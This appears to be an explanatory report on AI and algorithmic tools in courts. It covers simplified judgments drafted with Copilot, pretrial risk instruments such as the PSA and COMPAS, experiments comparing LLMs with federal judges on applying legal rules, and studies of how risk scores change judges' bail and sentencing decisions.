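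Judge Hesford also used AI after writing her judgment in the Family Court's *Re B* (2026). *AI in the family courts* recounts that an eight-month-old child had suffered a skull fracture while in the parents' care. Both parents had learning difficulties and would have struggled with an ordinary judgment. Legal Futures' *Court simplifies ruling for parents with learning difficulties in AI first* reports that Hesford prompted the judges' version of Copilot to make a simplified summary and a bullet-point version. She attached both to the judgment, and The Transparency Project quotes her note that all the advocates found them "immensely useful".

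English judges had written simplified judgments before, but writing them by hand takes time that a family judge may not have, and AI could make them routine. Hesford's versions were also easier to check than McNall's summaries, because she had just written the original and knew what a simplified version had to include. The parents' lawyers could also compare her versions with the original.

Simplifying a judgment can still change its meaning. Suppose a judge finds that one of two parents must have injured a child, but cannot tell which. A summary that reads "the judge decided you hurt your baby" would be easy to understand but would misstate the finding. The advocates' praise is good evidence that the versions in *Re B* were accurate, but weaker evidence that the parents understood them. A court could check their understanding by having each parent explain the findings back to their own lawyer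 in private.

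## Do algorithms predict or apply the law better than judges?

A good statistical model can probably predict which defendants will miss court better than most judges can. But the best evidence for this comes from a model that researchers built for a study, and the simpler tools that courts use may do no better than a judge. In experiments, recent LLMs have applied written legal rules more consistently than federal judges. Whether that makes them better at judging depends on whether a judge who departs from a rule has made a mistake.

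### How courts score risk

A risk assessment instrument is a formula or model that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss court or get arrested again. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), an instrument that US courts use before trial, computes its scores from nine factors about the defendant's age, charge and record. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on algorithms and judges, explain that its weights appear to come from logistic regression. In this method, each factor multiplies the odds of missing court by a fixed amount:

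Odds = baseline odds × r₁ × r₂ × … × r₉

The odds of missing court are the chance of missing it divided by the chance of attending. A 20 percent chance means odds of 1 to 4. If a past missed hearing doubles the odds (r = 2), the new odds are 1 to 2, which is a 33 percent chance. The PSA's designers apparently rounded the multipliers to whole numbers to make scoring easier.

COMPAS, a commercial instrument, is less transparent. It uses more than 130 undisclosed variables, according to *Psychological AI*, although researchers who tried to reconstruct it got close with a simple weighted sum. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one clear case of advanced machine learning in this field, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Complex models often add little here, probably because they have only a few basic facts about each person.

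Data can still correct people's guesses about which facts predict whether a defendant will come to court. *Algorithm Helps New York Decide Who Goes Free Before Trial*, from the New York City Mayor's Office of Criminal Justice, describes a newer release tool that the city commissioned, based on more than 1.6 million arrests. Defendants who gave a phone number and address were more likely to come to court. The city's old tool had asked defendants whether they expected anyone to come to their first hearing, but their answers turned out not to predict whether they would come to court.

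### What the accuracy figures mean

Researchers usually evaluate these tools by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that the tool gave a higher risk score to a randomly chosen defendant who missed court than to a randomly chosen one who attended, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A review of six pretrial instruments, including COMPAS and the PSA, found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73, so the tools rank such a pair correctly about two times in three.

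Suppose a court releases 1,000 defendants and 200 of them miss court:

| Risk score | Defendants | Missed court | Attended | Share who missed court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 500 | 45 | 455 | 9% |
| Medium | 300 | 75 | 225 | 25% |
| High | 200 | 80 | 120 | 40% |

Pairing each of the 200 people who missed court with each of the 800 who attended gives 160,000 pairs. The person who missed court has the higher score in 88,525 pairs, and the scores are tied in 46,950. Counting each tie as half a correct pair gives 112,000 correct pairs out of 160,000, or an AUC of 0.70.

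If the court had jailed everyone with a high score, it would have prevented 80 missed hearings and jailed 120 people who would have attended. Jailing the medium group as well would have prevented another 75 missed hearings and jailed another 225 people who would have attended. Whoever sets the threshold makes a value judgment about whether preventing one missed hearing is worth jailing three people who would have attended. Statistics can't settle that question, and a label such as "high risk" doesn't show that anyone made the judgment.

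The share of correct predictions is a poor guide to a tool's usefulness. Predicting that everyone in the high-risk group will miss court and everyone else will attend would be right for 76 percent of these defendants. Predicting that everyone will attend would be right for 80 percent, but it wouldn't help a judge decide anything.

AUC also has a weakness, because it measures only how well a tool ranks people by risk. If a tool reported a 60 percent risk for people whose real risk was 40 percent, it could have the same AUC as an accurate tool but lead judges to jail too many of them. Few studies check whether reported risks match real ones.

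### Why a tool cannot be fair in every way

The news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS risk scores in Broward County, Florida. The Center for Court Innovation's *Beyond The Algorithm* (2019) recounts that the overall error rate was similar for Black and white defendants, but that among people with no new arrest, COMPAS had wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants.

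Both results can come from the same scores. Suppose that in two groups of 1,000 people each, 40 percent of those rated high risk and 10 percent of those rated low risk are arrested again. The rating means the same thing in both groups, a property called predictive parity. But 500 people in group A are rated high risk, compared with 200 in group B. Of the 750 people in group A who are not arrested again, 300, or 40 percent, were rated high risk. In group B, 120 of the 840 who are not arrested again were rated high risk, or 14 percent.

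A tool could equalise those error rates by using different thresholds for the two groups, but a high rating would then indicate a different likelihood of rearrest in each group. As long as the groups' rearrest rates differ, an imperfect tool cannot have both predictive parity and equal error rates, so a court has to choose which kind of unfairness to accept.

The rearrest rates may be unfair. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, they will arrest its residents more often for the same behaviour, and a tool that predicts arrests will rate those residents as riskier. Missed hearings are a better outcome to predict, because they depend less on where police patrol.

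### What would jailed defendants have done?

Comparing a tool with a judge is hard because nobody knows how jailed defendants would have behaved if the judge had released them. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem.

Suppose two men have the same age, charge and record. One brings his employer to the hearing, and the judge releases him. The other arrives drunk, and the judge jails him. The first man comes back for his trial. The court's data don't include the employer or the drinking, so a researcher who has only those data might assume that the second man would have come back too, and conclude that the judge jailed a safe defendant.

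No one can observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, offers a partial solution for New York City, where chance largely determined which judge got which case and some judges were much more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The two sets of 100 should be alike. A model can then pick the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90, and the researchers can count those ten as jailed. They know how the other 80 behaved, because the lenient judge released them all, and can compare them with the 80 the strict judge released.

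Their model combined many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of earlier ones. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers had to try different assumptions about what would have happened on release. In their simulations, the model could reduce crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9 percent without more crime, but a court could not achieve both gains in full. "Crime" here mostly means missing court, though violent crime also fell, and racial disparities could shrink at the same time.

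The strict judges jailed additional people at every level of risk, not just the next-riskiest defendants. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people accused of minor offenses and to treat low-risk people accused of serious ones as dangerous. A model trained to imitate the judges did better than they did, presumably because it applied their habits more consistently.

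Some of these apparent mistakes may reflect a different aim. Posner and Saran (2026) point out in *Judge AI* that New York law required judges to consider only the risk of flight, but many also considered public safety and the seriousness of the crime. A judge who jails a man accused of a brutal assault may know that he would come to court if released.

The economist Ashesh Rambachan tried to separate judges' prediction mistakes from differences in their values. A strict judge and a lenient judge can both predict accurately and still disagree about how much risk to accept, so he looked for patterns of release that accurate predictions could not explain at any tolerance for risk. He estimated from 758,027 New York decisions that at least 20 percent of judges made systematic prediction mistakes. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions?* misinterprets this share of judges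 as meaning that algorithms would be 20 percent more accurate.

Rambachan found that replacing judges with an algorithm improved results when limited to decisions where judges made systematic mistakes. When the algorithm replaced judges in every case, whether results improved depended on how much one values avoiding jail compared with avoiding missed hearings. This is stronger support for using software to find decisions that need a second look than for replacing judges.

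The New York results also do not apply to the tools courts already have. A later analysis of a randomised trial of the PSA found that its recommendations alone would have been harsher than the judges' decisions, with more false alarms. According to *Psychological AI*, COMPAS predicts no better than low-paid online workers with little experience of the task. That comparison probably overstates the workers' ability, because in the best-known experiment the researchers told them after each guess whether they had been right. In later experiments, people without that feedback did considerably worse.

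Judges also have information that the tools lack. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) found that a few simple conditions could describe much of what judges in Harris County, Texas, decided. The researchers examined a sample of decisions that did not fit. Each mismatch came from an error in the records, a charge in another county that the data left out, or a detail of the case that the judge had mentioned but the data did not include. A judge whose decisions look erratic in the data may therefore be using information that is missing from it.

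### Hungry judges and rigged dice

The most famous evidence of judges' weaknesses is a 2011 study of Israeli parole boards by Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso. The boards granted about 65 percent of requests at the start of a session and almost none just before a meal break, and the rate jumped back up afterward. Danziger and colleagues suggested that tired decision-makers fall back on the safe option of denying parole.

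Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied that the order of cases was not random. Prisoners without lawyers usually went last in a session, and they might have lost at any time of day. Andreas Glöckner later used simulations to show that scheduling could explain at least part of the drop, because favourable decisions take longer and a board would avoid starting one shortly before lunch. The psychologist Daniël Lakens argued that the effect was too large for hunger to have caused it. Hunger may still have a small effect, but this study is weak support for using software in court.

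The evidence for other biases is better. Asylum judges differ enormously in how often they grant claims, even where cases are assigned at random, so differences between applicants cannot explain all of the variation. Some judges also seem less likely to grant a claim just after granting another, as if two good claims in a row were improbable. In a sentencing experiment, numbers from rigged dice influenced the sentences people chose for identical facts.

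Judges also consider fewer factors than they claim. In a bail experiment described by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, a rule with only two factors best accounted for the decisions of about three-quarters of the participants. Simple rules can work well, but a judge who uses one has less of an advantage over a nine-factor formula.

### A war crimes appeal

Anyone can check later whether a defendant missed court. It is harder to establish whether a ruling applied the law correctly, so Posner and Saran used experiments whose designers had decided in advance what the law required.

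*Judge AI* reused a case that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had given to 31 US federal judges. A war crimes tribunal had convicted a military leader of aiding atrocities, and he appealed. The question was whether the prosecution had to prove that he had specifically directed his help towards the crimes. Some judges received a precedent that supported the conviction, and others received one that supported reversing it. In one version of the case, the defendant regretted the violence and worked for reconciliation after the war, and in the other he publicly ridiculed the tribunal.

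The LLM GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times. It upheld the conviction in 98 percent of runs when the precedent supported conviction and in 76 percent when the precedent supported reversal. The defendant's character made no significant difference. The judges, by contrast, were about 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the conviction of the unsympathetic defendant, and the precedent had no significant effect on their decisions.

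GPT-4o still upheld three-quarters of the convictions that the precedent suggested reversing, which makes these results less impressive than they first appear. Judges were free to disagree with this precedent, so those rulings were not clear mistakes, but Posner and Saran suspect that the model was biased towards upholding lower courts. The 91 law students who did the same exercise responded more strongly to precedent, upholding 92 percent of the convictions it supported and 60 percent of those it did not.

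The evidence about the judges is also thin, because only about eight of them decided each version of the case. They upheld convictions more often when the precedent supported reversal. No theory of good judging explains this, and it could easily be chance. Three judges gave reasons that supported the opposite of the result they chose. GPT-4o never did this, but the judges had only an hour.

### A car accident

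*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran 2026) used a more ordinary dispute, which Daniel Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 federal judges. A woman is severely injured while her friend is driving, and a court values her pain and other non-economic losses at $750,000. Kansas law then capped such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska law had no cap. The accident happens in one of these states, and both people live in the other. The judge has to decide which state's law applies.

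Some judges had to follow a Wyoming rule that applies the law of the place where the accident happened. Others had to follow a South Dakota standard that applies the law of the state with "the most significant relationship" to the dispute. The designers took that state to be the one where both people lived.

In all 200 runs, GPT-5 gave the answer that the designers counted as correct, while the judges gave it 52 percent of the time. Which party was more sympathetic did not significantly affect the judges' answers, unlike in the war crimes case.

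The 52 percent figure combines two very different results. The percentages that Posner and Saran report imply that 48 judges had the South Dakota standard and only 13 had the Wyoming rule. Of the judges with the standard, 22 (46 percent) gave the expected answer, compared with ten (77 percent) of those with the rule.

The South Dakota standard leaves room for disagreement because judges must consider where the injury happened, where the people lived and where their relationship was centred. One judge chose Kansas because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment were all there. Posner and Saran doubt that such an answer was wrong, and they are probably right. But without the South Dakota cases, the only evidence that GPT-5 applies the law better than judges is that three judges departed from Wyoming's rule. All three departures helped the more sympathetic party, which is suggestive,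 but three cases are far too few to prove anything.

The experiment is better evidence that GPT-5 is competent at this kind of legal reasoning. Posner and Saran read the model's opinions and found them clear and accurate in every case. They also checked whether it recognised the experiment from its training data. It did not, and it sometimes confidently attributed the materials to the wrong scholar.

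### Other models and their biases

Gemini 3 Pro also gave the expected answer in every run of the car accident case. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 92 percent of runs and GPT-4o in 90 percent. Stronger models have come out since and would presumably do as well on similar questions.

GPT-4.1 scored only 50 percent. It was right every time under South Dakota's standard and wrong every time under Wyoming's rule, apparently because it always chose the law of the state where the parties lived. Human judges don't all make the same mistakes, so a litigant has some chance of getting a judge who applies the rule correctly. If every Wyoming court had relied on GPT-4.1, every litigant in this position would have got the wrong law.

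*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges who sentenced the defendants in two fictional cases. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' did. Less variation would benefit defendants, who should not get a longer sentence because of which judge they drew. But the comparison makes it easy to overrate an LLM's consistency, because one model answering repeatedly is more like one judge than like 123 different judges.

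Models can give sharply different advice. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes a test in which models advised someone whether to break a contract. GPT-5 recommended breaking it every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 3.9 percent of runs. Both had correctly calculated when breaking the contract would be profitable, so the difference was probably in whether they treated profit as a good enough reason. A court that buys one of these models also gets its answer to that question.

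LLMs show some human biases too. In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Liu (2026) gave five models an employment discrimination case and varied only the company's prestige. The models awarded 1.6 to 3.1 times as much against the prestigious company, compared with a human benchmark of three times. Some of this difference may be defensible, since a richer company may need a larger penalty to change its behaviour. An expert witness's university influenced the models less than it influenced people in earlier research. However, most of the models were more inclined than people to rate a victim as morally better just for being a victim.

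Liu ran each version about ten times and took the human figures from other studies with different cases, so the comparison is rough. The variation between runs is more worrying. The models applied a clear rule consistently, but they had no such rule for setting an amount of money, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's awards in the discrimination case ranged from $20 million to $325 million.

### Is departing from a rule an error or a skill?

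A formalist judge follows the legal materials regardless of the outcome. Legal realists think judges also respond to fairness and consequences, and many think this is good. On the realist view, GPT-5's perfect score could be a weakness.

Posner and Saran's *Judge AI* found that GPT-4o decided more like law students than like judges, and few people think students would make better judges. Posner and Saran argue that if experience teaches people to depart from precedent, doing so is probably part of the skill of judging.

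This argument is inconclusive because experienced judges may be better than students at running a trial or assessing a witness and still be worse at setting aside their feelings about a defendant. People can also learn bad habits from experience, especially if they seldom find out that they were wrong.

The car accident case gives the realists better support. Only 31 percent of the judges applied the Kansas cap, although 46 percent would have done so if all of them had given the expected answer. The others may have thought it unjust to take $500,000 from a badly injured woman. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down such caps. Kansas's did so in 2019, after the experiment, so the judges who resisted the cap were reacting to a problem that the court later recognised.

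A model that follows the law as written would not resist a bad rule in this way. Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o the version of the war crimes appeal with a sympathetic defendant and a precedent that supported conviction, and told it to decide as a legal realist. It wrote more about policy but, as before, upheld the conviction every time. Newer models may follow such an instruction better, but then whoever writes the instruction decides how far the model can depart from the law as written.

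Still, sympathy seems to have influenced the judges in the war crimes case, and none of them mentioned it in their reasons. A judge who writes that a cap is unjust, or that South Dakota's standard allows her to avoid it, gives the losing side an argument to answer on appeal. If she upholds a conviction partly because the defendant was rude about the court, but cites only the statute, his lawyer won't know to challenge that reason. Departing from a rule is easier to defend as a skill when the law leaves room for it and the judge explains why.

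Posner and Saran can imagine AI deciding some low-stakes disputes under mechanical rules, with human judges reviewing the results. The reviewers would need to compare many cases, because a judge who saw only one ruling could mistake GPT-4.1's error about Wyoming law for an ordinary slip.

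## How do judges' decisions change when they see a risk score?

A risk score usually changes a judge's decisions only a little. In the first randomised trial in a working court, the judge followed the recommendation in about one more case in 18 when it was shown. Seeing it had no detectable effect on how often the judge's decisions turned out to be wrong. Some statewide reforms changed decisions more, especially in borderline cases, but part of the effect faded within five years. Judges also differ widely around these averages, because a few overrule a tool for good reasons and many do not.

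### Agreement is not influence

Suppose a judge's decisions match a tool's recommendations in 70 of 100 cases. They would often match even if the judge never saw the recommendations, because both depend on the charge and the criminal record. For example, the tool would probably recommend releasing a first-time shoplifter, and the judge would probably do so anyway. To measure the tool's influence, researchers also need to know how often the two match when the judge decides alone.

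The trial, in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the PSA in this way. The judge saw its recommendation in about half of the cases, and the researchers knew what it was in the other half too. The figures below are calculated from the counts in Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
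| Decision matched the recommendation | 659 (69.9%) | 716 (75.5%) |
| Cash bail when the PSA recommended it | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| Cash bail when the PSA recommended release without payment | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| Cash bail in all cases | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

In Ben-Michael and colleagues' counts, the judge agreed with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in 69.9 percent of cases without seeing it. Seeing it raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about four points either way. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report in their review that judges who had the PSA followed it 70 percent of the time, but in the original counts that is the rate for cases in which the judge did not have it.

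The judge imposed cash bail more often when the PSA recommended it and less often when it didn't. These changes cancelled out, leaving the overall bail rate almost the same, so the overall rate hides the PSA's effect. The 5.6 points are also a net figure. If the PSA led the judge to decide against its recommendation in some cases, it changed more decisions than that.

### The trial in Wisconsin

Someone arrested in Dane County soon appears before a judge, who can require cash bail or release them on a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the trial, in which court staff calculated the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) for every case from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. They gave the judge a printout of it only if the case number was even. A clerk assigned the numbers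 in sequence, and prosecutors could not see which number was next, so they could not steer a case into either group.

The printout gave a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new arrest, and a yes-or-no warning about violence. It also gave a recommendation and the criminal history behind it. With or without the printout, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the person's job, family and time in the area. The published results cover 1,891 first arrests, about 40 percent of the cases in the trial.

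The judge could err by giving a signature bond to someone who then missed court or committed a new crime, or by demanding cash bail from someone who would have behaved well without it. Nobody can observe the second error in an individual case because of the selective-labels problem, but random assignment lets researchers compare how common it was in the two groups.

Both groups should contain the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Suppose that share is 70 in 100. If the judge gives signature bonds to 55 of those 70 in one group and 50 in the other, then 15 people in the first group and 20 in the second face needless bail. The researchers don't need to know the true share to calculate the difference of five, because the share is the same in both groups.

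Imai and colleagues found that 53.1 percent of cases with the PSA ended in a signature bond and no new crime, compared with 52.4 percent without it. Another 21.3 percent of cases with the PSA ended in a signature bond followed by a new crime, compared with 22.4 percent without it. Both differences favour the PSA, but they total less than two percentage points, and the margin of error is roughly seven points either way. Ben-Michael and colleagues used slightly updated data, adjusted for the defendants' characteristics, and also found no significant change in errors.

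The trial could have missed a small benefit or a small harm, so its result does not prove that the PSA was useless. But a large benefit was unlikely, because if the PSA changed only about 6 percent of decisions and every change corrected a mistake, the error rate would still have fallen by only about six percentage points.

### Harsher than the judge

The PSA recommended cash bail in 36 percent of cases, while the judge imposed it in 25 percent. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the PSA automatically would have led to substantially more needless cash bail than the judge's decisions did, whether or not the judge saw the PSA printout.

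Whether this makes the PSA worse overall depends on how bad needless bail is compared with new crime. The researchers tried counting one needless bail order as anywhere from a hundredth to a hundred times as bad as one release followed by a new crime. The judge's decisions were clearly better than the PSA's when the weight was at least 1.78. At lower weights, neither was clearly better, so the results are inconclusive for someone who cares much more about preventing crime than about avoiding bail. Cash bail also doesn't always mean jail, because some people pay it and go home.

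The harshness may come from the recommendation rather than the scores. A separate formula turns the scores into a recommendation, and local officials choose which scores trigger a bail recommendation. Dane County could keep the same scores and recommend bail less often.

The best way the researchers found to combine the judge and the PSA was to show the judge the PSA only when both risk scores were fairly high and the violence warning was on. That would have cut errors by about one percentage point. They also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an LLM from 2024, and it too was harsher than the judge. A current model with the whole case file might do much better, so this result is mainly a reason not to assume that a newer kind of software will fix the problem.

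The PSA may have affected men and women differently, although gender is not one of its inputs. In Imai and colleagues' counts, women received cash bail in 16 percent of cases with the PSA and 21 percent without it, while men received it in 28 percent with the PSA and 26 percent without it. Only 400 of the defendants were women, so the evidence is suggestive at best. The researchers found no significant effect of the PSA on racial differences among men.

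A larger weakness is that only one judge took part, as Raji and Liu (2025) point out in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*. That judge saw the PSA in every other case, which is not how a court would normally use it. A judge who wants to treat defendants consistently may ignore a printout that exists for only half of them. She may also learn from the printouts that, say, an old missed hearing matters little, and apply this to defendants who have no printout. Either response would make the PSA's measured effect too small.

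Raji and Liu also describe how wider use could weaken a tool's influence. A judge who sees too many high-risk warnings may not have the capacity to act on them all, and one who sees the tool make mistakes may stop trusting it. One judge's behaviour in half of her cases therefore may not reliably predict how judges across a whole state would behave.

### Kentucky's judges went back to their habits

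Kentucky has scored defendants since 1976, and a 2011 law required judges to consider the score in bail decisions. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), which uses data on more than a million criminal cases there, finds that judges changed the kind of bail they set, but the number of people released rose only slightly. The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the change, but that more than half of this rise had disappeared by early 2016.

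Bail decisions can change much more than the number of people released. For example, a man who would have paid $200 to go home before the reform may now go home without paying. He would have been released either way, though saving the $200 may matter a great deal to him.

Missed court dates and crime before trial also rose in Kentucky. The New York simulations by Kleinberg and colleagues had suggested that a good model could release more people without increasing crime. Kentucky's results don't refute the simulations, because the state used a much simpler tool and its judges often did not follow it. But the results do show that a simulation that assumes perfect compliance can reveal little about a real court.

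Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used the same reform to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a score. Kentucky's judges already saw the scores before June 2011. After that they also received a recommendation of lenient bail, but only for defendants whose scores were below a cut-off. The scale ran from 0 to 24, with 14 and above counting as high risk, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?*

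Suppose the cut-off lies between 13 and 14. A defendant with 13 points and one with 14 are almost equally risky, and judges know the scores both before and after the change. After the change, only the defendant with 13 points gets a recommendation of leniency. If judges become more lenient towards him but not towards the other defendant, the recommendation is the likely cause, because the judges have learned nothing new about his risk.

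Albright found that the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent for defendants near the cut-off. If judges had been lenient with 30 of 100 such defendants before, they would now be lenient with about 40. An earlier draft by Albright put the increase at 50 percent, so the exact size depends on the method. Even the lower figure is substantial, and it is consistent with the small change in total releases because it applies only to these defendants.

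### Did the recommendations widen racial gaps?

Kentucky judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score, according to slides by Albright. Stevenson, however, found that risk assessment had no effect on racial disparities in detention once she accounted for different trends across regions.

Geography may be part of the explanation. Suppose judges in mostly white rural counties adopt the lenient recommendations, but judges in a city with many Black residents do not. The statewide gap between Black and white defendants would grow even if every judge treated the two groups alike. Adjusting for regional trends removes that growth from the estimate, which is appropriate for testing whether individual judges became more biased. But a Black defendant in the city would still be less likely to benefit from the reform than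 a white defendant with the same score elsewhere.

Stevenson also measured detention, while Albright measured bail decisions, and a defendant can receive harsher bail but still pay it and avoid detention. Both results show that an equal score does not guarantee equal treatment when judges can choose whether to follow it, but neither shows that a tool has to widen racial gaps.

### Virginia's sentencing tool

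Virginia introduced a risk assessment at sentencing in the early 2000s to identify people whom judges could safely keep out of prison. Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac studied it in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024). In an earlier brief for the American Constitution Society (2018), they concluded that reforms in Virginia and Kentucky had little to no effect on incarceration. The tools recommended less incarceration for many defendants, but judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the recommendations.

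Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise when Virginia's judges departed from the tool's recommendations. Age, marital status and employment predicted more lenient sentences than it recommended, while being Black predicted longer ones. The tool's influence declined over time.

Some of these departures may be reasonable. A risk tool normally counts youth against a defendant, because young people are more likely to reoffend. A judge may treat youth as a reason for leniency, because a 19-year-old is less to blame for a reckless decision than a 40-year-old. Better prediction wouldn't resolve this disagreement, which is about the purpose of a sentence. Longer sentences for Black defendants can't be justified in this way, although unrecorded differences between cases might explain some of the gap.

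Stevenson and Doleac also estimated that if judges had always followed the tool, sentences would have been shorter, fewer people would have gone to prison, and reoffending would have risen slightly. They may have underestimated the rise because of the selective-labels problem: they assumed that people in prison would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score.

Brandon Garrett and John Monahan surveyed Virginia's judges for *Judging Risk* (2020) and found sharply differing attitudes toward the tool, along with the same wide variation in use. A defendant's chance of benefiting from the tool therefore still depended on which judge heard the case, one of the problems such tools are supposed to reduce.

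### Which overrides improve decisions?

An override is useful only if the judge knows something the tool has missed. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90 percent of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The few successful judges appear to have used relevant information that the tool lacked. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe how the researchers collected details that the algorithm did not use, such as homelessness and aggravating circumstances, from the case reports. Adding these details to a model improved its predictions of the successful judges' decisions but worsened its predictions of the other judges' decisions.

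They were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The unsuccessful judges were more likely to jail people with an address in another state. An out-of-state address was a poor predictor of misconduct, even though someone who lives far away might seem less likely to come back.

The study covered only 62 judges, so the one in ten who overrode the algorithm successfully were about six people. That is too few to say what those judges have in common, but enough to show that always trusting the judge and always trusting the algorithm are both poor rules. A court could tell its judges which of their reasons for overriding have predicted missed hearings, and let them keep using those.

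These results seem to conflict with those from Dane County, where the judge did better than the PSA. That judge may have been unusually good, or the recommendation tested there may have used a harsh threshold. A tool can rank defendants by risk better than a judge does and still recommend bail for too many of them. Overruling it then corrects for the threshold, even if the judge is worse at ranking.

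### What experiments and interviews add

Laboratory experiments can test the same person or the same case with and without advice, but most participants are not judges. In an experiment by Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), participants changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2019) found that people with a risk score predicted more accurately than people without one, but less accurately than the algorithm alone. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise both experiments.

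Participants in Green and Chen's experiments were also more willing to raise their estimate of a defendant's risk in response to the algorithm when the defendant was Black. In a later experiment, risk scores changed what people considered important. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) cites this experiment as evidence that scores can make people too sensitive to risk and less attentive to other relevant factors. If judges respond the same way, a score could lead them to give risk more weight even without changing their estimate of it.

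Judges interviewed about a risk score used it so differently that it is hard to describe a typical response. In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022) asked eight sitting judges from two states to think aloud while they decided hypothetical cases with the PSA. One said of its recommendations, "I never look at these", and considered them invalid for domestic violence. Another accepted the recommendation when the score was very low or very high and examined the details when it was in the middle. A third tended to follow the PSA when it was close to the judge's own view, for the sake of consistency.

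A fourth judge said, "I've been asked to defer to the PSA," and explained that officials were trying to find out how well it worked. But one of the researchers, who had attended the training, remembered the trainers telling judges that they kept the final decision, but that nobody could evaluate the PSA if they never followed it. Judges were officially free to disagree with the PSA, but at least this judge apparently took the trainers' request as something close to an order.

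Judges' accounts of their own decisions are weak evidence of how risk scores affect them. People tend to underestimate how much algorithmic advice influences them, and judges have a professional reason to play it down. Yacoby and colleagues did not compare the judges' answers with their decisions in court.

The same study tested whether explanations help. After each decision, the judges saw how the recommendation would change if one fact were different, such as one fewer missed hearing, which was meant to show how sensitive the PSA was. The judges at first thought that the defendant's record had changed. In a real hearing, that confusion could lead a judge to jail someone because of a conviction the defendant doesn't have. Once the judges understood that the record hadn't changed, they ignored the explanation, even after extra training. One judge said that a big jump in the recommendation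 after a small change would make him question the PSA, so a few well-chosen examples might still help during training.

### Why a recommendation can matter more than a score

Anchoring is the simplest explanation for a score's influence. A judge who would have guessed a 20 percent risk sees a high score and raises her guess to 30 percent. This may be reasonable if the score contains information she lacked, but anchoring can also happen when the score adds no information. Anchoring cannot easily explain Albright's result, because Kentucky's judges had the scores before and after the recommendations were introduced.

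Blame fits that result better. If a judge releases a man who then attacks someone, newspapers may ask why. A judge who can answer that the official tool recommended release has some political cover. McLaughlin and Spiess model the opposite situation, in which a judge goes against a recommendation to detain and the release goes wrong. Let N be the harm of detaining someone who would have behaved well, H the harm of a release that goes wrong, and B the extra blame for having ignored the tool. The judge detains when:

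Risk of a bad outcome > N / (N + H + B)

Suppose a judge thinks a release that goes wrong is three times as bad as a needless detention. Without a recommendation, the judge detains anyone with a risk above 25 percent. If the tool recommends detention, the judge may expect extra blame for a release that goes wrong. If that blame makes such a release five times as bad as a needless detention, the threshold falls to about 17 percent. A defendant with a 20 percent risk would now go to jail, although the judge's estimate of his risk is the same. A recommendation to release can raise the threshold by reducing the blame the judge expects. If a release that goes wrong then seems only twice as bad as a needless detention, the threshold rises to 33 percent.

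The model implies that a tool can do harm by making recommendations when its predictions are uncertain. McLaughlin and Spiess propose that it should sometimes return "don't know", so that the judge can use her own information without fear of making a mistake after going against a recommendation. The Dane County results suggest something similar, since the best rule there was to show the PSA only in extreme cases, but the estimated gain was very small.

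Judges' distrust could explain why the influence of these tools fades. Judges hear about a released defendant who commits a crime, but they never hear about a jailed defendant who would have come back to court. A judge who follows lenient recommendations therefore sees their failures much more clearly than their benefits. After a few bad cases she may return to her old habits, even if the recommendations are good on average. Nobody has shown that this happened in Kentucky, where the novelty of the law may simply have worn off.

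Judges also distrust scores for reasons that go beyond individual cases. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) examines how judges' worries about legitimacy affect their use of scores. A score that misrepresents a defendant can make the judge who relies on it look bad, which gives judges a reason to use scores selectively. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises research that traces judges' resistance partly to the organisations they work in. If so, more accurate scores will not be enough to make judges use them.

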